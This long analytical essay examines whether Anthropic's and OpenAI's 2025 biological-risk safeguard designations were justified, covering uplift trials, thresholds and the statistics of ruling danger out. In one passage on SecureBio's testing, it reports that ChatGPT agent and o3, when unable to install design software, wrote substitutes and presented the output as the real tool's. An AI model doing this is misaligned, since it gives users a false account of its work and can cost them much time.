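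For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied on the argument that small improvements add up. That is a reasonable argument for acting at some point, but it doesn't show which step matters. GPT-5 fits the condition least well, because its designation was mostly a rehearsal. A rehearsal can still be worthwhile as practice, but that value would be much the same if GPT-5 were harmless.

Anthropic had left itself room to remove the protections, and a company can switch off a classifier quickly, but finding a reason to do so proved difficult. By February 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests, and the company wrote that it could no longer argue strongly that their risks were low. By then it had also released three later models, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, under ASL-3. OpenAI explained why it had designated ChatGPT agent but did not say what would lead it to reverse that decision.

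### The charge that the companies acted too late

The critic Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, thinks the developers should have worried earlier. He published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* in June 2025, after the Opus 4 launch and before OpenAI's first High designation. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had declared models free of dangerous abilities without explaining how their test results showed it.

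Stein-Perlman's main example was o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed on the cusp of High capability. OpenAI reported four biological tests. It said that scores on the first were nearing the maximum, and Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 had matched or beaten human experts on the others. To him these results seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous abilities, and OpenAI hadn't said what result would have changed its mind. OpenAI originally reported that o3 scored 43% on one of these tests, which covered laboratory troubleshooting, and that the median expert scored 42%. In July it wrote that o3's score fell after further work to remove contamination (answers that a model can find online instead of working out). That weakens the comparison with experts but doesn't explain what result would have changed OpenAI's mind.

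Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" get users through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. But the company published results from only six multiple-choice tests and didn't compare them with human scores. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 partly on the grounds that it was less capable than Opus 4, and Stein-Perlman replied that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. If he is right, the decision to clear Sonnet 4 is weaker evidence than it first appears that Anthropic decides carefully when to apply safeguards, because it shows that the company was willing to clear a model but not that the clearance was justified.

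Stein-Perlman also thought companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. He accepted that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but objected that Meta had concluded this from tests that couldn't support it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), a review of recent releases, made a milder version of the same complaint and urged developers to be more open where their reporting was limited.

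By late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, pointed out that a developer that can't show its model is harmless must instead show that its safeguards work. In the decision rule, this means showing that r is reasonably large.

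Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence, though not a complete case, that their safeguards against misuse were fairly robust. He thought the other two had given much less. He was more doubtful about security, because Anthropic's standard didn't cover threats from many of its own insiders and OpenAI had said nothing substantive about which attackers it could keep out. But he didn't regard the current danger as enormous, and wrote that almost all the risk comes from more powerful future models.

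His criticism is awkward for the developers because it follows from their own defence. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on that system's launch, he noted that the system performed similarly to earlier models such as o3. If a small chance of disaster was enough to justify safeguards in July, it is hard to see why a model "on the cusp" didn't justify them a few months earlier. OpenAI could reply that the safeguards weren't finished then, and that waiting for them might have delayed o3. But that reason concerns delay, whereas OpenAI had presented its decision on o3 as a judgement about what the model could do.

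## What the developers' own tests showed

No company can test directly whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so Anthropic and OpenAI relied on substitutes such as written plans, exam questions, computer exercises and the opinions of specialists. The results for Claude Opus 4 were mixed. Those for ChatGPT agent showed it was only slightly more capable than o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier without the High designation.

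### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

For the most realistic test in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic hired novices through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no hints about which tools would help. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans using a detailed rubric that covered the key steps.

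The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of each score to the control score, which was 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. In the previous round of testing, Sonnet 3.7's uplift was 1.53× under Deloitte's updated marking scheme.

Opus 4 helped novices write much better plans, but every participant's plan, with or without a model's help, contained what Anthropic called critical failures, presumably mistakes bad enough to make the plan fail. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* qualified this finding by reporting that plans written with Claude 4 models had "substantially fewer critical failures" than the control group's. A plan with fewer fatal mistakes still fails, but someone who keeps trying has fewer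 left to find.

The groups were small, so the margins of error are wide. If the true averages were as close together as the two ranges allow (38% for the control group and 50% with Opus 4), the uplift would be about 1.3×. If they were as far apart as possible (12% and 76%), it would be about 6.3×. Neither extreme is likely, but a second trial of the same size could easily have produced a noticeably different ratio.

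Even so, the other large developers had published little comparable work. When the non-profit Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, its *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Ho and Berg mention trials by OpenAI and Meta, but those involved earlier models.

### Where Anthropic drew the lines

Anthropic judged the trial against two thresholds. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk.

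Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was in the acceptable range, below the lower threshold of 2.8×, but Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. With a control score of 25%, the threshold corresponds to a score of 70%. The Opus 4 group scored 7 points below that, with a margin of error of 13 points, so a different group might have crossed the threshold by chance.

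Treating a near miss as a reason for caution is sensible with groups this small, but it makes the threshold less informative. Anthropic didn't say how far below 2.8× a model had to score to avoid the safeguards. We know only that Sonnet 4's 1.70× was low enough, together with its other results, and that Opus 4's 2.53× was too high.

Anthropic was also cautious in choosing the thresholds. It wrote that text-based trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence. Success in a written trial is therefore weaker evidence of danger than success in a laboratory, so Anthropic could have required a higher uplift in written trials. It kept a similar threshold to be conservative.

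The upper threshold has the more basic problem that Ho and Berg spotted: from a control score of 25%, it requires 125%. The alternative measure, raw uplift, does not help. If it means the difference between the two scores, a raw uplift of 0.8 requires the assisted group to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggested that Anthropic may instead have used this formula:

raw uplift = (assisted score − control score) / assisted score

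On this definition, Opus 4 had a raw uplift of (63 − 25) / 63, or about 0.6. But a raw uplift of 0.8 means the control score is one fifth of the assisted score, which is the same as 5×. With a control score of 25%, the assisted group would again need to score 125%.

If scores stop at 100%, the highest possible uplift in the trial was 4×. Even if every participant with Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the result would have fallen short of Anthropic's threshold for significant risk. The trial could have shown that the risk was acceptable or left the question open, but it could not have shown that the risk was significant. Under either definition, the upper threshold can be reached only if the control group scores 20% or less. Anthropic may have expected a weaker control group, though it didn't say so.

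When commentators raised the 125% problem, Anthropic replied that it measures uplift in many ways and knew this metric was a bit odd in how it caps out. That reply suggests that scores do stop at 100%. With it, Anthropic also conceded that this trial alone could not have settled the matter.

The mistake made a finding of significant risk harder to reach, so it can't have made Opus 4 look more dangerous than it was. But it supports the critics' complaint that Anthropic had not worked out what result would count as proof.

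### The other tests of Opus 4

Anthropic ran several other biological tests related to the CBRN-3 threshold. The table compares the results for Opus 4 with those for Sonnet 4.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Rule out below 0.5, rule in above 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
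| Virology task 2 | Rule out below 0.5, rule in above 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology benchmark | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| General laboratory benchmark | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Not on all four |
| Evading a commercial screening safeguard | Full success in at least one case | None | None |

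The two virology tasks provided the strongest evidence of danger. Each was a long exercise that combined design on a computer with written laboratory protocols. On the first task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, which is above Anthropic's rule-in threshold, so it crossed at least one of the lines Anthropic had drawn for danger. Anthropic wrote only that the results on the two tasks increased its level of concern.

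The 0.83 is limited evidence of danger because it is barely above the threshold and is the best of five attempts. Most of the improvement over earlier models also came from the design part of the task rather than the laboratory protocols. On a different biology test, Anthropic preferred the average score to the best one because an attacker couldn't check which of the model's answers were correct. A similar objection applies here. Using the best attempt makes sense when a company wants to be sure that a model is safe, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the model is dangerous.

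Sonnet 4's scores of 0.55 and 0.635 raise a different problem. Both are in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic was reassured that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", although a model has to score below 0.5 to be ruled out. The company had other grounds for clearing Sonnet 4, including the planning trial and the opinions of outside specialists, but participants in the trial used an earlier version that Anthropic said was probably less capable. This gives some support to Stein-Perlman's doubts about whether the company had shown that Sonnet 4 was safe enough for ASL-2.

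The knowledge questions gave less reason for concern. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with those of people with relevant doctorates. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 questions, well below the threshold of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, so on this measure the models had stopped improving. Anthropic gave the test less weight because human marking made the scores unreliable. But the planning trial also relied on human markers, and Anthropic treated a result below the threshold in that trial as a reason for concern.

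Anthropic described the virology benchmark as saturated, meaning no longer useful. The benchmark, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that figure, so the test could no longer rule out danger for any newer Claude model that matched it. Ho and Berg thought the label was probably a mistake, because the highest score by any model at the time was 43.8%, from OpenAI's o3. Researchers could still use the benchmark to track progress, though not to show that a model was safe.

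Ho and Berg also considered it substantially more informative than the other two public benchmarks that developers commonly used, because its questions target practical knowledge that people rarely write down. The result therefore deserves more weight than the word "saturated" suggests. But Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 even though both passed this test, so it evidently didn't consider a pass enough to require stronger safeguards.

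Anthropic also had biosecurity specialists at Deloitte probe the models for three days, a practice known as red-teaming. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but performed poorly in other key parts and made critical errors that would have prevented "many actors" from succeeding. Sonnet 4 had improved in some areas, but in their view not enough to increase harm.

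Anthropic's measures aren't fully independent, which weakens its defence that it uses several. Deloitte marked the planning trial, supplied the red-teamers, wrote the knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its specialists misjudged what makes an attack difficult, the mistake could affect all four measures.

None of these tests took place in a laboratory, but Anthropic had run a small laboratory pilot in 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with an earlier version of Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, so there was little room for the model to help. Anthropic thought the pilot suggested that unwritten practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many people believe. A pilot with eight people doing simple tasks is weak evidence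 either way, and Anthropic was helping to pay for a larger study.

Anthropic's tests did clear Opus 4 of a more serious danger, that of substantially helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources. This is the next threshold, and it is tied to ASL-4 protections. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model tested was clearly below the level at which Anthropic would worry. An outside expert who spent two days with Opus 4 found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and unlikely to give experts a worrying amount of help. Anthropic concluded that the model was far from this threshold, so its tests could still rule out a danger, even though they couldn't do so for Opus 4 at the lower threshold.

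The evidence was also almost entirely about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. A US government agency assessed nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic doesn't publish those results.

### What OpenAI's study of novices measured

OpenAI also ran an experiment with novices and found no large benefit from ChatGPT agent. This result does not show that the system was harmless.

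OpenAI recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. After at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, they took two one-hour quizzes, one with access to the agent and the other with access to search engines and other resources but no language model. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about a biological threat, either anthrax or the toxin abrin. A group of experienced testers had tried out the method first.

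On the abrin quiz, participants averaged 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. Each average came from 33 to 48 people, so the study was much larger than Anthropic's.

OpenAI measured the agent's effect using Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It designed the study to detect a d of 0.6, which it called a large effect, and tested whether the agent's effect was greater than that. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Here a p-value is the probability of results at least this favourable to the agent if its true effect were exactly 0.6, so values this high are good evidence that the effect was smaller.

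But they don't show that the agent gave no help. The published averages and margins of error imply an effect size (d) of roughly 0.25 for abrin and close to zero for anthrax. The 5.8-point gap on the abrin quiz has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +15 points, so it is compatible with either no benefit or a moderate one.

More importantly, the study doesn't show that the underlying model was harmless, because participants used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, had removed the safeguards for its planning trial. A participant with the agent might have scored poorly because the model lacked the information or because it refused to provide it. OpenAI presented the experiment as a test of its safeguards and described it as "some additional reassurance" that novices couldn't readily get dangerous help. It reported no matching trial of novices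 using the model without safeguards.

The study is reassuring about the product OpenAI released, but it provides little evidence about whether the safeguards were necessary. Critics can't fairly cite it to show that the High designation was a false alarm. OpenAI's defenders can't give the safeguards all the credit either, because a model with little dangerous knowledge might have produced the same scores.

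### Whether ChatGPT agent was more dangerous than o3

The best evidence about the model itself comes from tests of a version without safety training. Stein-Perlman observed that the agent performed similarly to o3, and this is true for most of the written tests.

One of these tests had 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The agent scored no higher than earlier models, and every model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than any other model but below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On multiple-choice questions about obscure practical knowledge, the agent and all the other models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

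A model can therefore score higher than most experts on one test of practical knowledge and lower than the typical expert on another. As with o3, OpenAI didn't say what score would have counted as High capability.

SecureBio, which assessed the agent for OpenAI, found a clearer difference. Eight of its staff concluded that the agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that required little searching, but better when it had to find and combine information from several sources. They thought this gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious person.

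The supporting numbers are small. On ten very difficult biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which gives any new system an advantage. On 15 hard virology questions chosen in a similar way, the agent failed just as o3 had. It did worse than o3 on two other question sets, apparently because the product changed during testing and began answering after only a few seconds of reasoning.

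The agent's results on practical computer exercises were just as uneven. It had a nearly perfect record on one design exercise. It partly succeeded on another, which involved getting around a control on access to pathogens, and avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. But when it couldn't install some biological design software, it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real tool's. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same. A novice who believed that output could waste a lot of time.

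OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes and saw substantial potential for it to help people, particularly graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

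The definition of High capability concerns novices. The experts expected the people who would benefit most to be those who already had some of the skills a novice lacks, so their finding fits the threshold imperfectly. OpenAI had also identified help to experts as a danger and designed its safeguards to cover it, but that danger isn't part of the definition.

ChatGPT agent seems to have been better than o3 at research that involves a lot of searching, and about the same at most other things. That is a plausible reason to worry a little more about it, since gathering scattered information is a large part of planning an attack. But the published results don't show that the High threshold lies between the two systems. They are compatible with OpenAI having applied the designation to ChatGPT agent too early, or having failed to apply it to o3 when it should have.

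### Epoch AI's verdict

About five weeks before the release of ChatGPT agent, Ho and Berg concluded for Epoch AI that the evidence of danger was weak but the activation of ASL-3 was "largely justified". They based this partly on the limits of benchmarks. About 40% of Anthropic's biological tests and half of OpenAI's were sets of exam questions that a computer can mark. Ho and Berg considered a poor score on such questions reassuring but a good one "highly ambiguous", because exam questions leave out so much of the real work. By mid-2025 models were getting good scores on nearly all of the public benchmarks, so developers could no longer use poor scores as an easy way to show that their models were safe, but the good scores were not convincing evidence of danger.

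Ho and Berg thought the danger was more credible because AI had beaten expert virologists on SecureBio's questions, though they remained sceptical about inferring real help from an exam. They judged that the tests covered enough of the process to make the danger plausible. Anthropic's position was similar. It had admitted in the system card that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and it later wrote that the size of the risk was debated within the company.

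Someone who puts the burden of proof on the claim of danger could accept all of these findings and still call ASL-3 premature.

Ho and Berg wanted harder tests, including laboratory trials, perhaps every six months, but they doubted that even these would settle the question. A trial could exaggerate the danger by giving participants a working laboratory, which a real attacker might lack. It could also understate the danger, because a real attacker might be more determined than a paid volunteer and have much more time.

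## Why ruling danger out differs from proving it

A developer that cannot show that a model is safe has not shown that it is dangerous. More testing doesn't always settle the question, for logical, statistical and practical reasons.

### One success and many failures

If a novice makes a dangerous pathogen with a chatbot's help, we know that it can happen, but no number of failed attempts proves that it can't. The claim "this model cannot help a novice" covers every user, prompt, route to a weapon and tool someone might connect to the model, and testers can only try some of these.

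Testers' results depend on how hard they try and which version of the model they test. On one set of biology questions, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. On one virology task, the finished Claude models did better than the versions without safety training, which testers use to see a model at its most dangerous.

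The testing budget also affects the result, because a model that fails on a small budget might still succeed on a larger one. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* looked at a task in which models and people designed RNA sequences. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and worried that the test had understated the model's ability.

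However, danger is harder to prove than this logic suggests, because the companies' thresholds measure a model's help against a past baseline. One novice's success could be due to luck or talent, so proving that a model has crossed either threshold also requires knowing how often novices succeed without it.

### What ten failures are worth

Suppose 10 novices try a task with a model's help and all of them fail. If each has a probability p of success, the chance that all 10 fail is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

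(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

So ten failures out of ten are compatible, at the usual level of confidence, with about a quarter of all novices succeeding.

For larger groups, we can use a shortcut called the rule of three. With n people and no successes, we solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for groups of more than 30.

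By this rule, it takes about 300 failures without a success to bound the rate at 1%, and about 3,000 to bound it at 0.1%. Anthropic's planning trial had 8 to 10 people in each group, and every plan contained critical failures. If we count each plan as a failed attempt, the upper bound for novices using Opus 4 is between 26% and 31%, depending on group size. This bound also assumes the volunteers were typical of the people who might attempt an attack.

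An upper bound is higher than a best estimate, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire when the numbers inform a decision. It recommends combining the data with whatever else is known, and notes that different ways of assuming ignorance can give conflicting answers. After ten failed attempts, two standard ways give average estimates of 8.3% and 4.5% for the success rate. Someone whose earlier evidence was worth about 100 attempts with a 1% success rate would now estimate about 0.9%. A developer that used the 26% upper bound in a cost-benefit calculation would probably exaggerate the danger, and one that used zero would ignore it.

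### "No significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

Researchers conventionally call a difference "not significant" if its p-value is above 5%. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, complained that people often misread such results. Alderson (2004), in an editorial with the same title, explained that the studies may have been too small to exclude an important difference. Altman and Bland gave an example in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004). A trial had concluded that removing children's adenoids was not effective against further ear infections, although its results were compatible with the operation lowering the risk by 18 percentage points.

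The largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices is easy to misread in the same way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models without safety classifiers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Opus 4 and o3. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

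Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

Other results favoured the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. For growing cells, the rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight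 than the main result.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The internet group's rate was much lower, which left them only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Critics can fairly cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models didn't transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help.

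### How to show that an effect is small

Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which tests whether AI helps. An equivalence test checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin that researchers choose before they see the data. A full equivalence test sets a limit in both directions, but only the limit on help matters here. Researchers conclude that the effect is small only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Imprecision therefore makes it harder to conclude that the AI is safe, whereas in a superiority trial it makes it easier to report "no significant difference".

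The required size depends mainly on the margin. Suppose 6% of novices succeed without AI, AI makes no difference, and researchers want a 90% chance of confirming this at the 5% level. An approximate formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 8.6 × 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / (margin)²

To show that AI adds less than 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 390 people per group, roughly five times as many as in the trial by Hong and colleagues. To show that it adds less than 2 points, they would need about 2,400 per group, and for less than 1 point, about 9,700. Each participant might spend weeks in a laboratory.

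Researchers can't test whether danger has been ruled out until someone chooses a margin, and neither the CBRN-3 nor the High capability threshold gives a number. The closest substitute is the 2.8× uplift that Anthropic treated as acceptable in its planning trial. Opus 4's measured uplift was below 2.8×, but if we take the published margins of error as 95% intervals, its true uplift could have been as high as about 4.4×. By this standard, Anthropic was right not to clear Opus 4 on that trial. However, the upper bound for Sonnet 4 is about 3×, so the trial alone didn't quite clear that model either.

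A defender of mid-2025 models could say that they passed an equivalence test in a real laboratory, because the top of the confidence interval in Hong and colleagues' trial was 2.62, below Anthropic's 2.8× limit. That argument is better than "no significant difference", but it is fragile. Anthropic set the limit for scores on written plans, nobody chose it as the margin for this trial, and one more success in the AI group would have raised the top of the interval to about 3.1. Hong and colleagues also cautioned against using their results to estimate the worst case.

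OpenAI's study of ChatGPT agent can also be read as an equivalence test, but its margin is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Why easy tests stop working first

Ruling danger out is easier than proving it when a model is weak, because weak models fail exams that a computer can mark in minutes. Proving danger usually takes a trial with human participants. Anthropic described such tests as "much harder and more complex to execute", so most of its tests were rule-out evaluations.

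This advantage disappears as models improve. According to Ho and Berg, AI systems were mostly below expert level on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 and clearly above it on most of them by mid-2025, so developers needed harder tests. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

Two of Ho and Berg's examples show that passing an easy test can mean little. In one benchmark, models had to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Another benchmark often resembled a science quiz and was designed partly to help developers make models forget hazardous information. A model could do well on both and still be little use to a novice.

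As harmless models improve, more of them pass the test, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of danger. To use invented numbers, suppose that before testing we think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that every dangerous model passes. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to 69%. If 60% of harmless models pass, because models have become good at exams in general, a pass raises it only to 16%. In both cases, a fail would still rule out danger.

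A model can be too capable for its developer to rule out danger even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company wrote that quick tests alone couldn't support a strong argument that biological risks were high, and that results from slower studies, including the trial by Hong and colleagues, remained ambiguous. By the time these slower studies finish, developers have also released more powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during that eight-week trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended.

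The same thing happens outside biology. Anthropic had a programming test in which a model writes code to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. If a model succeeded in fewer than 20% of its attempts, the company concluded that it couldn't do software jobs that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, both above 20%, so Anthropic stopped using the test to rule out that ability. But it had harder programming tests that a computer could mark, and it could ask its own engineers how useful the models were. In biology, a harder test may need a laboratory and hundreds of volunteers, so a model can stay in the middle zone for much longer.

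### Drugs, aircraft and criminal trials

Institutions that can't wait for certainty decide in advance who has to prove what. Amodei compared AI with drugs and aircraft, and the anonymous biologist on Cremieux's blog disputed the comparison.

Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which has to run trials and persuade a regulator that a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks before selling it. The company doesn't have to show that the drug is harmless. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure still leaves a possible risk of up to 1 in 1,000, so regulators keep watching for side effects after approval. AI developers, like drug companies, know far more about their products than their customers do. But nobody can test a model with a representative sample of terrorists the way a trial tests a drug on people with the disease. Drug regulators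 also weigh benefits, which aren't part of the definitions of CBRN-3 and High capability.

The biologist argued that misuse of medicines isn't a major cause of death in India and Turkey, even though both countries control medicines more loosely than the United States. This is evidence about how strictly to control access to medicines, many of which have already been through trials, but it is little evidence about whether manufacturers should have to run those trials.

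Aviation is a better comparison for rare disasters. Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft have to show that a catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, which conventionally means a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Showing this through flights alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a fatal combination would occur.

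Anthropic tries something similar when it studies bottlenecks in making a weapon and uses a probabilistic model to estimate the chance of getting through all of them. If an attacker has to complete five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If an AI model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the total rises to about 8%, so modest help at each step can make success about 2.5 times as likely. But Anthropic has little data on real attempts, whereas aircraft engineers have decades of failure records. Attackers would also adapt to get around safeguards, which worn aircraft parts don't do.

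The biologist replied that airlines kept an excellent safety record after the United States deregulated them in 1978. But that reform removed controls on fares and routes and kept aircraft certification. The biologist also accepted that some certification is probably good.

In a criminal court, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and an acquittal doesn't establish innocence. This standard suits the critics' view that we should presume a product safe until someone shows otherwise. It also reflects the fact that the attacker, not the developer, commits the crime when a product is misused. But courts demand so much proof because they can imprison people. The law requires less proof for smaller intrusions, such as searching a house, and airport staff scan every passenger's bags without suspecting anyone in particular.

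The criminal standard would therefore be reasonable for sending a developer to prison, and something close to it might suit a permanent ban on a model. It is a poor fit for a company's decision to add a classifier to its own product. The aviation approach best fits the size and rarity of the feared disaster, but developers can't yet do the calculation nearly as confidently as aircraft engineers can.

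### Whether anything could meet the demand

Critics reply that no technology can be proved safe. They are right if proof means certainty. Nobody can prove that a new search engine will never help a murderer, and drug companies and aircraft manufacturers don't have to meet that standard either.

Anthropic's rule required only evidence that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. Its decisions to clear Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 may be disputable, but they show that a model could pass. The 2023 baseline also supports this, because an ordinary search engine from that year would have provided no uplift.

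The objection is harder to answer for things that do provide uplift. A practical university course in virology would probably help a novice far more than Opus 4 would, yet nobody asks universities to rule out that a student will become a terrorist. Defenders can answer that a course trains a few dozen people in front of teachers who might notice something odd, while a chatbot serves millions of people in private. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it depends on the number of users and the lack of supervision, which the capability thresholds don't measure.

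The critics' reply also gets stronger as models improve. Once the quick tests no longer work, a developer needs a trial large enough to rule out even a modest effect, and that trial would probably finish after the model was out of date. Developers can still clear models of more serious dangers, as Anthropic did when it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. But for help to novices with known weapons, developers could clear some models in 2025 and may now be unable to clear any leading one. "We cannot rule it out" would then be true of every new flagship model, so it would no longer help us identify the more dangerous ones.

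## Whether a precautionary designation can be shown to be wrong

If "we cannot rule it out" is true of every leading model, critics can fairly ask what would make it false. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if an observation could contradict it. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could have measured a different figure during the eclipse of 1919. He complained that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain equally well why one man drowns a child and another dies trying to save one. Critics who call AI warnings unfalsifiable think the warnings resemble Adler's theory.

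Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both concern uplift, which researchers can measure, at least in principle. If the companies had meant only that their models could help some novice somewhere, nothing could have refuted them. Popper also noticed that no search, however long, can refute a claim of this kind, such as "there is a black swan somewhere".

### What would refute a designation

A designation combines three claims: that the developer cannot rule out the danger, that the model gives novices significant uplift, and that safeguards are warranted. Any one of them could be wrong even if the other two were right.

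"We cannot rule it out" describes the developer's evidence on a particular date, so it is false if the developer already has results good enough to rule the danger out. For Opus 4, those results would have been roughly scores below 0.5 on both virology tasks, an uplift well under 2.8× in the planning trial, and specialists reporting little useful help. If Opus 4 had scored 0.3 on both tasks and the uplift had been 1.1×, any reader of the system card could have seen from Anthropic's own tests that the claim was false. But Anthropic never said how it would combine good and bad results, which left it a lot of room for judgement. If a study cleared Opus 4 a year later, Anthropic would have to stop repeating the claim, but the claim would still have been true of what Anthropic knew in May 2025.

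Neither company claimed in 2025 that its model gave novices significant uplift, although OpenAI's Boaz Barak came close when he called the risk "very real". To refute that claim, researchers would need an equivalence test with an agreed margin. Without that margin, they couldn't refute it because "significant" is vague, but a developer could fix this by giving a number for how much uplift counts as significant.

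"Safeguards are warranted" is a judgement about what to do, so Popper's criterion doesn't apply to it directly, just as it doesn't apply to a decision to buy fire insurance. But the judgement depends on facts. In the rule p × r × L > C, evidence that p or r is tiny, or that C is large, would count against it. If anyone could download a model as capable as Opus 4 and run it without classifiers, guarding Opus 4 would remove very little risk, and r would be close to zero. Because Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, the designation could still be correct in that case, even though the safeguards would be nearly pointless.

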